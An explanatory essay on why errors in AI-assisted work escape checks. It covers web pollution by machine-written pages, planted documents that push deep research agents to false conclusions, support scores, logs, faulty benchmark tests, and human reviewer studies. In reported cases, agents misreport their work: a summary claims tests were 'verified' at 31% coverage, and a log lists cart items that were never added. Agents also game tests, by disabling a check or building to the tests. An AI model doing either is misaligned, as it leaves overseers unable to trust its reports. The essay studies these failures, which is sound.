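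Such pages are already on the open web, and AI systems are retrieving them, according to *RAG Collapse* (2026). Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, measured how far such pages might displace other sources. For each of 1,000 questions, they took ten pages from Google's results. They then had a small language model write twenty new articles by combining some of those pages, as a cheap content farm might, and added the articles to the original ten pages one at a time.

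When machine-written articles made up 67% of the pool, they filled about 80% of the top ten search results, both with a traditional keyword ranker and with one that used a language model. They also made up 82% to 87% of the pages the AI system cited, but the accuracy of its answers barely changed, from 68% to between 68% and 70%. Another AI model judged the machine-written articles to be right more often than the pages they drew on (67% against 52%).

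The experiment showed that machine-written pages narrowed the evidence behind the answers while nothing visible changed, but it did not show that they made the answers worse. A reviewer who opens three citations may be reading three mixtures of the same few originals, so an error in one original could appear in all three. The experiment deliberately created the flood of machine-written pages, and real search engines may filter some of them out.

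Machine-written pages rarely look careless, so fluency doesn't show whether a person wrote them. Yu and colleagues suggest flagging text that reads smoothly but seldom attributes its facts to anyone. Another clue is whether a second article names people, places or organisations that the first left out. A reporter who covered the event separately will usually name some, while a rewrite adds few. Metales and colleagues built a test on this idea that separated machine rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly. But it recognised only 17% of the articles that human newsrooms had derived from a shared source, so although a low score is good evidence of copying, a high score is weak evidence of independence.

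### Planted documents

All the faults so far can arise without anyone wanting to mislead. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied documents made to support a false conclusion. They tested deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. To avoid polluting the real web, they added the documents only to the material that the agents could retrieve. They combined two open systems with three language models each, gave each combination 100 research tasks, and used an AI model to count how many reports adopted the false conclusion. This judge model agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300 reports.

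Without a planted document, no report reached the false conclusion. With one, an average of 54.7% did. Adding more documents had little effect, and the share peaked at 61.0% with three. Placing the documents near the top or the bottom of the search results also made little difference. Documents presented as research papers misled the AI 61.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for social media posts arguing for the same conclusion. Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports after one document and 54% after three, even though it could also search the live web.

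Some kinds of false text do less harm. In a second test, Yu and colleagues added machine-written pages with plausible but wrong facts to their pool. A ranker that used a language model kept almost all of these pages out of the top ten results. With the keyword ranker, they made up 19% of the top ten by the end, but the AI system cited almost none of them and its accuracy fell by only two to three points. These pages were mass-produced, unlike the carefully prepared documents in the first experiment.

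Zhu and colleagues also tried two defences on one of the open systems, in which 60% to 76% of reports had adopted the false conclusion. Telling the agent beforehand to verify its evidence reduced that share to 37% to 57%. Having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim reduced it to 20% to 58%. The second agent searched the same contaminated material, so it could find the planted document again and take it as support. With one of the three models, both defences together did worse than either alone.

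A person reading a planted document would probably find nothing wrong with it either, since it looks like a paper and its arguments read like a paper's. But each false conclusion either contradicted an authoritative record or depended on something invented, such as an institution, event or result. The researchers kept only the 5,933 documents that five AI models with web search had each judged misleading when asked about each document on its own, so the unanimous verdicts are not a detection rate. They do mean that a search for the right name could have exposed each lie that remained.

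### Why support scores stay high

Developers often monitor these systems with automatic scores, such as faithfulness or groundedness, that measure whether the documents support the answer. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) prints the instructions for one such scorer, an AI model that graded answers from a Danish encyclopedia's question-answering system. The scorer must use only the provided sources, not prior knowledge, and it gives an answer the top mark of 5 if the sources support every claim.

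Scores like this catch real faults. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited public AI research tools in August 2025 and found that their citation accuracy ranged from 31% to 79%. In the missed-error formula, a support score can help reduce r, the share of reasoning errors, but it doesn't change s, the share of source errors.

The score depends only on the answer and the documents. Suppose the clinic's guideline recommends 10 mg and the AI writes "10 mg". That answer is wrong if the 2025 trial took place and the right dose is now 5 mg, but right if the trial never happened. The scorer receives the same text in both cases, so it must give the same mark, however well it reads. The same argument applies to a retracted study, a planted paper or a machine-written page. Copied claims can make the score more misleading if it rewards answers for having several supporting documents.

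If the search had also returned the society's new list, the scorer might have detected that the two documents disagreed, and some scorers penalise an answer that contradicts any of its sources. But then the doctor could have seen the new list too.

Testing answers against a list of known correct ones works better. It would catch the wrong dose, as long as somebody had updated the list, but it would have missed the narrowing of sources in Yu and colleagues' experiment, where the answers stayed as accurate as before.

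Tuning a system for a high support score can also make source errors worse. The easiest way to raise the score is to tell the model to stick to its documents, and in tests by Ahmed and colleagues that instruction roughly doubled the harm from outdated documents. Scoring reinforces the habit when it follows the error classification of Leung and colleagues, which counts relying on training knowledge instead of the retrieved documents as one of sixteen kinds of mistake. That rule is sensible when the documents are right and the model's memory is doubtful. At the clinic, though, an AI system that remembered the new trial and wrote "5 mg" would lose marks, while one that wrote "10 mg" would get a score of 5.

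## How do tool outputs and logs mislead them together?

A document can be out of date or dishonest, and most reviewers know to ask who wrote it. They are less suspicious of a program's output, because nobody wrote it to persuade anyone and the same command usually gives the same result. But a program can produce misleading output if its input data is wrong, and a test checks only what its writer thought to check.

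### Who wrote the record?

In an invented example, a wholesaler's finance manager asks an AI agent for the value of all orders placed in the second quarter. The agent queries the company's database, gets £2,100,000 and writes a short report. The trace the manager receives can contain records written by the database or other software, the AI's summary of what the database returned, and results from checks the AI wrote or set up.

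The database's log records the text of the query, the time, the number of rows and the total. The AI did not write the log, so it is good evidence that the query ran and returned this figure. The manager can also use the log to find a reasoning error, such as a query that left out the last day of June, but it is not evidence that the orders in the table are right.

A genuine log can also mislead reviewers. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case, adapted from a real problem, in which an agent's checks of its connection to an outside service all passed. The software had reused a stored response without contacting the service, so the checks did not show whether the connection worked. A log is also less reliable if someone could change it undetected. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how AI agents' steps are recorded, found that existing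 systems often record sources or tool calls, but their published descriptions did not establish that anyone could detect tampering.

The AI's summary is weaker evidence than the log. If it reads "I queried the orders table and the total was £2.1 million", the manager knows what the model wrote, but needs the log to confirm that the query ran. Agents have sometimes misreported their own actions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), a Microsoft study based on interviews with 17 software developers, describes a gap between what an agent says it is doing and what it does. A summary can also make the work sound more complete than it is. In an example from *SCATE* (2026), Google's Gemini CLI agent reported that it had "generated and verified" a set of tests that covered only 31% of the code's branches (the alternative paths a program can take).

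The agent may also write its own check, such as a script that adds up the orders week by week and compares the result with its quarterly total. If the figures agree, the log will accurately record that. The match rules out some arithmetic errors, but the agent chose what to compare. If it misunderstood the request, the script probably contains the same misunderstanding.

A line such as "all checks passed" could come from any of these records. Before relying on it, the manager needs to know which program or person wrote it and who decided what to check.

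### A correct total from a faulty table

Suppose now that the company really took 10,000 orders in the quarter, worth £2,000,000. A faulty import loaded 500 of them, spread over the three months, a second time and gave each copy a new order number, so the table has 10,500 rows. The copies average £200 each, like the rest, and the database correctly adds up the rows and returns £2,100,000. The AI reports that figure faithfully, so its answer is supported but not correct.

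The manager is suspicious and tries several checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Run the same query again | £2,100,000 |
| Run it on a new computer with freshly installed software, connected to the same database | £2,100,000 |
| Ask a different AI system to write its own query | £2,100,000 |
| Compare the average order with last quarter's £200 | £200 |
| Ask the payment company what customers paid for the quarter's orders | £1,985,000 |

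Neither running the query again nor using the new computer could reveal this error, because the duplicates are in the table that every query reads. Rerunning the query would have revealed a passing fault, such as a connection that dropped halfway through, and using the new computer would have revealed a fault in the old one's software. The average order value doesn't reveal the duplicates either, because they raise the total value and the number of orders in the same proportion. A total 5% above what the manager expected could easily look like the result of a good quarter.

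The payment company counted money, which the import did not affect. Its figure is not exactly £2,000,000, because a few customers have not paid yet, but the gap of £115,000 is far too large for late payments to explain. The gap doesn't show where the error is, but it gives the manager a reason to look for it.

The example depends on the copied rows having new order numbers. If they had kept the old ones, a query counting distinct order numbers would have found 10,000 among the 10,500 rows. The shared material would then have been enough to reveal the error, but only to someone who thought to run that query.

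### Tests that reject correct code

Programmers use tests much as the manager uses the database. A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A coding agent and the person who reviews its changes often look at the same test results. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers, several of whom treated a pass as a guarantee that the code was correct, though some of them added that this depends on the quality of the tests.

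The best measurements of test quality come from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from open-source Python projects. A model is given a project's code and a description of a bug, which it must fix. The benchmark then runs tests that the model has not seen. Unlike in an ordinary project, the model and its judges don't share these tests during the work, but everyone who reads the scores relies on them.

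OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the task description in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. For example, one task was to improve a tool that draws diagrams of code. Its tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", but the description didn't give that name, so working solutions that used a different name failed. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that o3 had not solved consistently. The audit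 found about 82 faulty tasks, or one in six of the 500.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents working under human supervision judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The company put the figure at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another audit of the whole set, which judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This lower estimate counted only tasks that nobody could fairly be expected to solve, while OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too easy to pass.

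Most of the faults in both benchmarks cause good work to be rejected. The exception is what OpenAI calls low-coverage tests, which check so little that an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%.

But people are more likely to find faulty tests that reject good work than ones that accept bad work. Three experts reviewed each task before it entered SWE-bench Verified in 2024, and they still missed tests that rejected good work. People found those tests by investigating why strong models kept failing. A test that accepts bad code produces no failure to investigate, so an audit that starts from failed tasks will seldom find it.

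A model can also pass a task's tests by relying on memory. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. For one task, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's published release notes. Someone who saw only the pass would have thought the model had worked out the solution from the description.

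### Code that passes its tests and is wrong

Researchers need a comparison other than the tests themselves to find bad code that the tests accept. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, took passing SWE-bench Verified repairs by three AI tools and compared them with the repairs that the projects' own developers had written. The benchmark runs only some of each project's test files, and when the researchers ran all of them, 7.8% of the passing repairs failed.

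They then had a language model write new tests to find inputs on which the AI's repair and the developers' repair behaved differently. It found such an input for 29.6% of the passing repairs. A difference isn't always a mistake, so the researchers inspected 77 of these repairs by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. They estimate from this that about 11% of all passing repairs were incorrect.

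One of the wrong repairs was to a mathematics program that failed to create certain points. The program checks that a point's coordinates are not imaginary numbers, and in one mode that check rejected every point, including valid ones. The developers' repair corrected the check, whereas the AI's repair switched it off in that mode. With the AI's repair, the error message disappeared and the tests passed, but the program accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

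*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives another case from SWE-bench Verified, in which the correct repair to the web framework Django has to change two functions. The developers' test checks the output of only one. An altered repair that makes the other function behave wrongly passes every original test.

Sun and colleagues deliberately produced such errors by making 500 changes across 100 software projects with detailed documentation. Each change contradicted the documentation but passed all the existing tests. One kind of change made a program that marked answers accept answers with a similar meaning where the documentation required an exact match. The 500 changes don't show how often agents make such mistakes, because the researchers selected changes that the tests would miss.

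For these errors, unlike the duplicated orders, the reviewer receives the faulty code. A reviewer who reads it closely enough could find the mistake without any outside source. For the imaginary coordinates, that meant looking up how two other functions in the program worked. Someone who reads only the test results will not find the mistake.

Code can pass its tests and do what the task asked, yet still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter it. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers review 296 changes written by AI systems, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written them. Most of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that their projects had already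 accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so their judgments vary a good deal. Even after an adjustment for this, they would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed.

Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the program, while others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The "about half" figure therefore uses a much broader definition of failure than the 11% figure, which counts only incorrect repairs. The AI systems also had only one attempt and could not respond to comments, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR therefore does not conclude that AI systems are incapable of writing acceptable changes.

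### Tests that the AI wrote for its own work

The tests discussed so far were written by a project's developers, independently of the AI's solution. An agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in both. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), mostly at the Chinese technology company Tencent, had ten agents build 73 software features in stages and checked each stage with hidden tests. In 73.8% of the stages, the last test that the agent ran on its own work passed. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with about 44% of the remaining stages and 50.4% of all stages. A reviewer who saw that the agent's own test had passed would therefore have learned very little about whether the work would pass the hidden tests.

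Weak tests can mislead reviewers by passing even when the code is broken. In one task from *SWE Atlas* (2026), an agent using GPT-5.4 had to write tests for a function that processes incoming email. *SWE Atlas* evaluated the tests by replacing the function with one that only returned zero. The tests still passed because the agent had used a mailbox with no unread messages, for which the correct result is also zero. A better test would have used unread messages and checked that the program marked them as read.

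The agent's tests can also reject correct code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) report that the human developers' correct code passed the agents' tests in only 30% to 56% of cases. Those tests probably checked details of the agent's solution, or its reading of the request, that other correct solutions don't have to share.

Giving the agent good tests in advance doesn't remove the problem. In *Building to the Test* (2026), researchers asked agents to build a software library, which is code for other programs to use. Agents that could run the official tests while they worked put the tested behaviour directly into a throwaway demonstration program. The tests passed, but the library was missing or unused.

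Tencent's study and Cuadron and Gupta's both treat hidden tests as the truth, but OpenAI's audits give reason to doubt those tests. Some of the failures the studies count may be good work that a faulty test rejected. The Tencent team removed seven defective tasks and checked the rest by hand, while Cuadron and Gupta had three families of AI models compare every task description with its tests. These checks make large errors less likely, but OpenAI's experts had also reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified.

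Cuadron and Gupta also measured the effect of uncorrected mistakes. They gave ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, series of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the last, and told them nothing about their results. Requests that started from code with an undetected mistake failed about twice as often as those that started from sound code. Models asked to judge finished code were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

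In a further test, after each failed request, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed it one attempt at a repair. The share of series that ended with every hidden test passing rose from 51% to 59% on average. Agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes after this message, and between a quarter and a half when told which test had failed. But the repairs also raised the share of series in which a working feature broke along the way, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

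## What do reviewers miss when they are given the AI's record of its work?

The clinic's reviewer caught four out of five of the errors she could have found in her material, but that figure was only an illustration. In experiments, people checking AI work have often caught about half of such errors, and sometimes fewer. In the largest of these, most people who missed an error were confident that the work was right.

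### Watching an agent use a browser

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three Microsoft Research studies, each with 12 participants who worked at a large technology company. They reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser for its user. The agent's trace consists of a plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

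The researchers first had each participant run three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in a restaurant's online cart, list a cooking site's tuna appetisers in a file, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could watch the browser live, take it over or change the plan, so the results reflect the work of both the person and the agent. One of nine pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

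In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant read this entry and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. This was a source error, because the false entry was in the trace itself. The cart was an independent reference, and the participant could have checked it in the same interface.

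In the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price in six of the attempts, so it estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three found the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants learned of this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

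Some errors got through because people didn't mind them. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and thought five was probably good enough.

### Shorter summaries of the trace

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. A citation display gave a short explanation of the answer, with links from its phrases to screenshots. A specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, used the displays to judge the agent's finished answers. The full trace was always available beside the displays.

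| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

The figures for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments. Each display also had its own questions, so easier questions may explain some of the difference. Participants using the specification took longest over wrong answers and consulted the full trace most often.

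People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page, and the flowchart showed the plan more clearly than it showed how the agent read each page. Others were reassured simply because there was evidence. One accepted the answer because the display showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of".

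The researchers made the displays by hand and followed the trace even where it was wrong, so a display marked an unfinished step as complete if the trace did. Such displays can make a trace quicker to read, but they repeat its errors. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, makes the general point that "a human check is only as strong as the layer it can observe".

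For the last study, the researchers built an interface that combined the specification with the full trace, and compared it with the ordinary trace. Twelve new participants each used both to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (73%) with the ordinary trace and 37 (77%) with the new interface. The published averages imply that the new interface didn't help them find more errors, because they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each. The gain came from two correct answers that they rejected with the ordinary trace.

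When participants found an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 without it. But the interface also raised their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted, from an average of 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. There were so few of these cases that the true effect on confidence could be anything from almost nothing to very large. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the prominent green ticks beside each requirement contributed to the higher confidence.

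Participants in this last study missed nearly half of the wrong answers, even though they could freely use the open web as well as the agent's material and many redid the task themselves. They did have a soft limit of five minutes per answer, and several said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life.

### The paths the agent didn't take

A participant in the study of the three displays complained that citations make reviewers follow the agent's own path: "We can only validate by the path they go through". A participant in the last study said they could check particular facts but couldn't tell whether the agent's search was complete.

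*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) shows how much a result can depend on which analysis an AI agent chooses. Agents analysed the same datasets and reached opposing conclusions. Reviewers with PhD-level statistical training then judged 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. They saw the research question, a description of the data and a structured summary of the agent's choices, such as which cases to leave out and which variables to control for. They found no major methodological error in most of the analyses, and the researchers concluded that the opposing results came from sound analyses. The reviewers agreed with each other only weakly (0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement).

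A reviewer who receives one such summary will probably approve it, because nothing in it would show that another defensible analysis of the same data supported the opposite conclusion. The reviewer can come away too confident in the summary's conclusion even if the analysis contains no reasoning or source errors.

### Code that passes the supplied checks

A larger experiment tested whether people catch errors they are clearly able to find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied automatic checks in two others, and passed those checks but contained a planted defect in the remaining two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

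In one task, the agent's program was supposed to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants could find the defect from the task description and the code alone.

They found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

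| How the attempt ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Almost everyone did some checking of their own, so telling people to check would have changed little. The most common failure was using a check that could not have exposed the defect, such as asking the agent to review its own code without saying what to look for.

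In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, the participant rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly lower for defects they missed than for defects they fixed. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had dealt with the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they had and 5.8 minutes when they hadn't, although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

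A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task whose code had failed the checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive. Participants' success rate was 28% before they saw their results halfway through the session and 51% afterward, perhaps partly through practice, while their average confidence barely changed.

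The 39% can stand in for d, the chance that a reviewer catches a visible error, in the missed-error formula. If d is 0.4 instead of 0.8, a single reviewer of the clinic's 1,000 answers misses about 43 of the 60 errors, 25 of them visible and 18 hidden. Adding a second reviewer reduces the total to about 33, while looking up each dose in the specialist society's list instead reduces it to about 32. The look-up's clear advantage at d = 0.8 nearly disappears at d = 0.4. The 39% is probably too low for ordinary errors, though, because the experimenters chose defects that would pass the supplied checks.

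### What researchers and developers do without prompting

Participants in laboratory tasks are told that there is something to judge. To see what people do without being told this, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers, mostly PhD students, think aloud while using chatbots for half an hour on their own research. The participants didn't know that the study was about verification.

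Many participants left the chatbot to check its claims, often by searching for a reference in Google Scholar or looking up its author, and this is how they found invented references. One participant asked three times for sources on a new research topic and received references in perfect academic format, some of which did not exist. Others followed links to missing or unrelated pages.

Such a search shows that a paper exists and where it appeared, but it is less likely to reveal that later research has overturned the paper's findings. Some participants judged papers by the journal's reputation, which would not help much with this problem either.

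One participant did run into an error in the shared material. The research tool Consensus had wrongly labelled a paper as a systematic review, a type the participant didn't want. The chatbot had called the paper a "study", but the participant distrusted the chatbot, believed the label and discarded the paper.

What participants already knew strongly influenced what they checked. They became suspicious when a claim contradicted what they knew, but people new to a topic often knew too little to notice a contradiction. One participant came across an unfamiliar term and accepted it as useful because it was new. Several put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or thesis. Six noticed inaccuracies and let them pass, usually because the point didn't matter to them. Another participant checked a quotation, found it in the paper and then left the next two unchecked. The method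 probably understates how often people accept a claim without checking, because the researchers couldn't record decisions made silently.

A few participants compared different chatbots' answers and took agreement as a good sign. Similarly, one developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave two coding agents the same prompt and trusted the result more if they agreed. Other people look for reassurance in the number of sources. One person interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) wanted "three different places, three different sources" with each answer, while others thought one credible source was enough. Agreement between AIs and the number of sources are both less reassuring when the pages behind them are copied from one another.

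Besides relying on tests, the developers in the interviews took other shortcuts, such as reading the agent's plan and assuming the agent had followed it. They skimmed its summaries for anything odd and seldom watched it work. They tended to trust the agent more when they knew little about a subject. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that they "looked legit". But another developer approved every line because colleagues might ask exactly how the code worked.

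These interviews date from July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company. They show which habits the developers reported, but not how many errors they missed because of those habits.

### Physicians and AI-drafted notes

Doctors also increasingly receive AI drafts of replies to patients' messages and of consultation notes. A note can be wrong because it leaves something out, and then the reader has no faulty sentence to notice. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded speech, says that omissions may be especially hard for clinicians to spot.

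An experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) points the other way. Physicians reviewed material with planted errors and caught omissions about as often as factual errors, according to Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. This comparison doesn't show how many errors the physicians missed, because both rates could be high or both could be low.

Fox and colleagues found that AI models were much better at detecting added or altered information than missing information. They gave models the transcript of a consultation and two versions of the note, one complete and one flawed. Across eight ways of setting up the check, the models scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained added or altered information, but only 50% to 63% of the time when information was missing. Guessing would give 50%. The models did better when they first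 listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A human reviewer could do the same.

A doctor who signs a consultation note is usually better placed to catch errors than the one who checked the blood-thinner dose, because she was at the consultation. In a separate audit by Fox and colleagues, two of three commercial products wrote physical examinations into the notes of telephone calls. A doctor who had been on the phone would know that no examination took place, whatever the software's transcript contained. This may help explain why, in *For the record*, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from speech recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%.

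The evidence on AI-drafted replies to patient messages is mostly about how clinics use the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such replies. In pilots at real clinics, few clinicians used the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing before they were sent. Editing rates don't measure how well clinicians find errors, because a clinician can improve the tone of a reply and leave a wrong dose in place.

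### Experiments with a faulty source

Most experiments on reviewers use AI work with reasoning errors or missing steps, which reviewers could detect from the correct material available to them. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) planted errors in four of ten statements about website traffic. In two, the AI misreported a correct calculation, for example by turning "1,844 times higher" into "over 2,000 times higher". In the other two, the code left out a filter, so that a figure for visitors of all ages appeared as the figure for those aged 45 to 70. The traffic data was correct. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) planted 25 false claims in a research paper written by an AI agent and gave machine-learning researchers both the paper and the code.

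*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists further user studies by how the error entered the AI's work. The errors include wrong quiz answers, wrong predictions in a maze and an invented reply from a fictional customer. The study that comes closest to using a faulty source put made-up source content into the participants' workflow and recorded whether they copied or corrected it.

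None of these experiments measures how often people approve an answer that accurately repeats a false document. A brief search found no experiment that does, though one may exist. We therefore can't assume that the catch rates of 39% to 65% apply to errors in the source documents. How many of those errors real reviewers recognise from their own knowledge remains an open question.

A direct test would not be hard to set up. Researchers could give reviewers AI answers that accurately reflect their source documents, along with the documents themselves, half of which would be current and half superseded. They could then count how often the reviewers approved each kind of answer. Adding some answers that misread a current document would show whether the same reviewers catch reasoning errors more often than source errors. The outdated documents could come from the collection made by Ahmed and colleagues,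 who have so far tried them only on language models.

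## Do reviewers who know something the AI does not catch more errors?

Several studies have looked at people who worked alongside a machine, or checked a document, with information that the machine or the document lacked. Most of them did better with the extra information. The benefit was slight for radiologists who could read a patient's history, and very large for an editor looking for invented data in medical trials. No experiment seems to show how often reviewers recognise a faulty document from their own knowledge.

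### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

A chest X-ray is often ambiguous without some knowledge of the patient. A cloudy patch may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, the patch is probably pus from pneumonia, but if there has been no cough, cancer becomes more likely.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured the value of knowing something the AI does not. They had 227 professional radiologists read X-rays of past patients from Stanford University's hospitals under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with an AI model's predictions, with the clinical history, or with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability that it was present and said whether to follow it up.

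Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers had five experienced chest specialists judge every patient from the X-ray and the history. A finding counted as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%. The researchers then measured the gap between each radiologist's probability and that verdict, scored as 1 for present and 0 for absent. The gap averaged 0.22 over the whole experiment.

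The clinical history reduced the gap by 4.0%, or about 0.01. The AI's predictions did not reduce it on average, although the AI alone agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. The history helped radiologists no more when they also had the AI's predictions than when they had the history alone. So the history made them slightly better at diagnosis, but there was no sign that it made them better at using the AI.

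Even the small gain needs some caution. The five specialists who set the standard for accuracy had read the same histories, so part of the improvement may come from giving the radiologists the information behind that standard, whether or not it brought them closer to the truth. The experiment also did not plant errors in the AI's predictions, so it measured accuracy, not how many of the AI's mistakes people caught.

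The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each finding but no explanation. Agarwal and colleagues first released their study in 2023, and the August 2026 revision is still about that model. They leave open whether their conclusions apply to generative AI.

### Counting one X-ray twice

When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their own probability estimates moved 18.3% closer to them. This helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out. The researchers offered some participants a cash bonus for accuracy, but it made no significant difference.

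Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgment (automation neglect). They also treated the two as separate pieces of evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray (signal dependence neglect). They made the second mistake even though they had learned in their training for the study that the AI used only the X-ray.

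Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients have a certain disease, so the odds are 1 to 4. A particular shadow is four times as common in X-rays of patients with the disease as in X-rays of those without it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should multiply the odds by four, which makes them even, or 50%. Now suppose the AI responds only to the same shadow and also reports 50%. Its report adds no information, so the right answer is still 50%. A radiologist who treats the report as independent evidence counts the shadow twice, multiplying the odds by four again to get 4 to 1, or 80%.

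Double counting can even move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI also picks up other details, and this time it reports 40%. Of 100 patients with this shadow, 50 are ill, so her estimate from the shadow alone is 50%. Say the AI gives about 40% to 18 of those 50 and to 22 of the 50 who are healthy. Then 18 of the 40 patients with that score, or 45%, are ill, and she should lower her estimate slightly. If she treats the report as separate evidence, she will instead raise her estimate to 73%, because 40% is twice the usual rate of the disease.

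The researchers fitted a formula to the radiologists' answers:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (log of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds from her own reading)

The AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should change the odds. For an ideal reasoner, b and d are both 1, and the factor is adjusted for what she has already seen. The formula fitted best without that adjustment, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. With these weights, the radiologist in the example would move from 50% to about 56%. Giving the AI little weight makes her mistake smaller, but her estimate still rises when it should fall.

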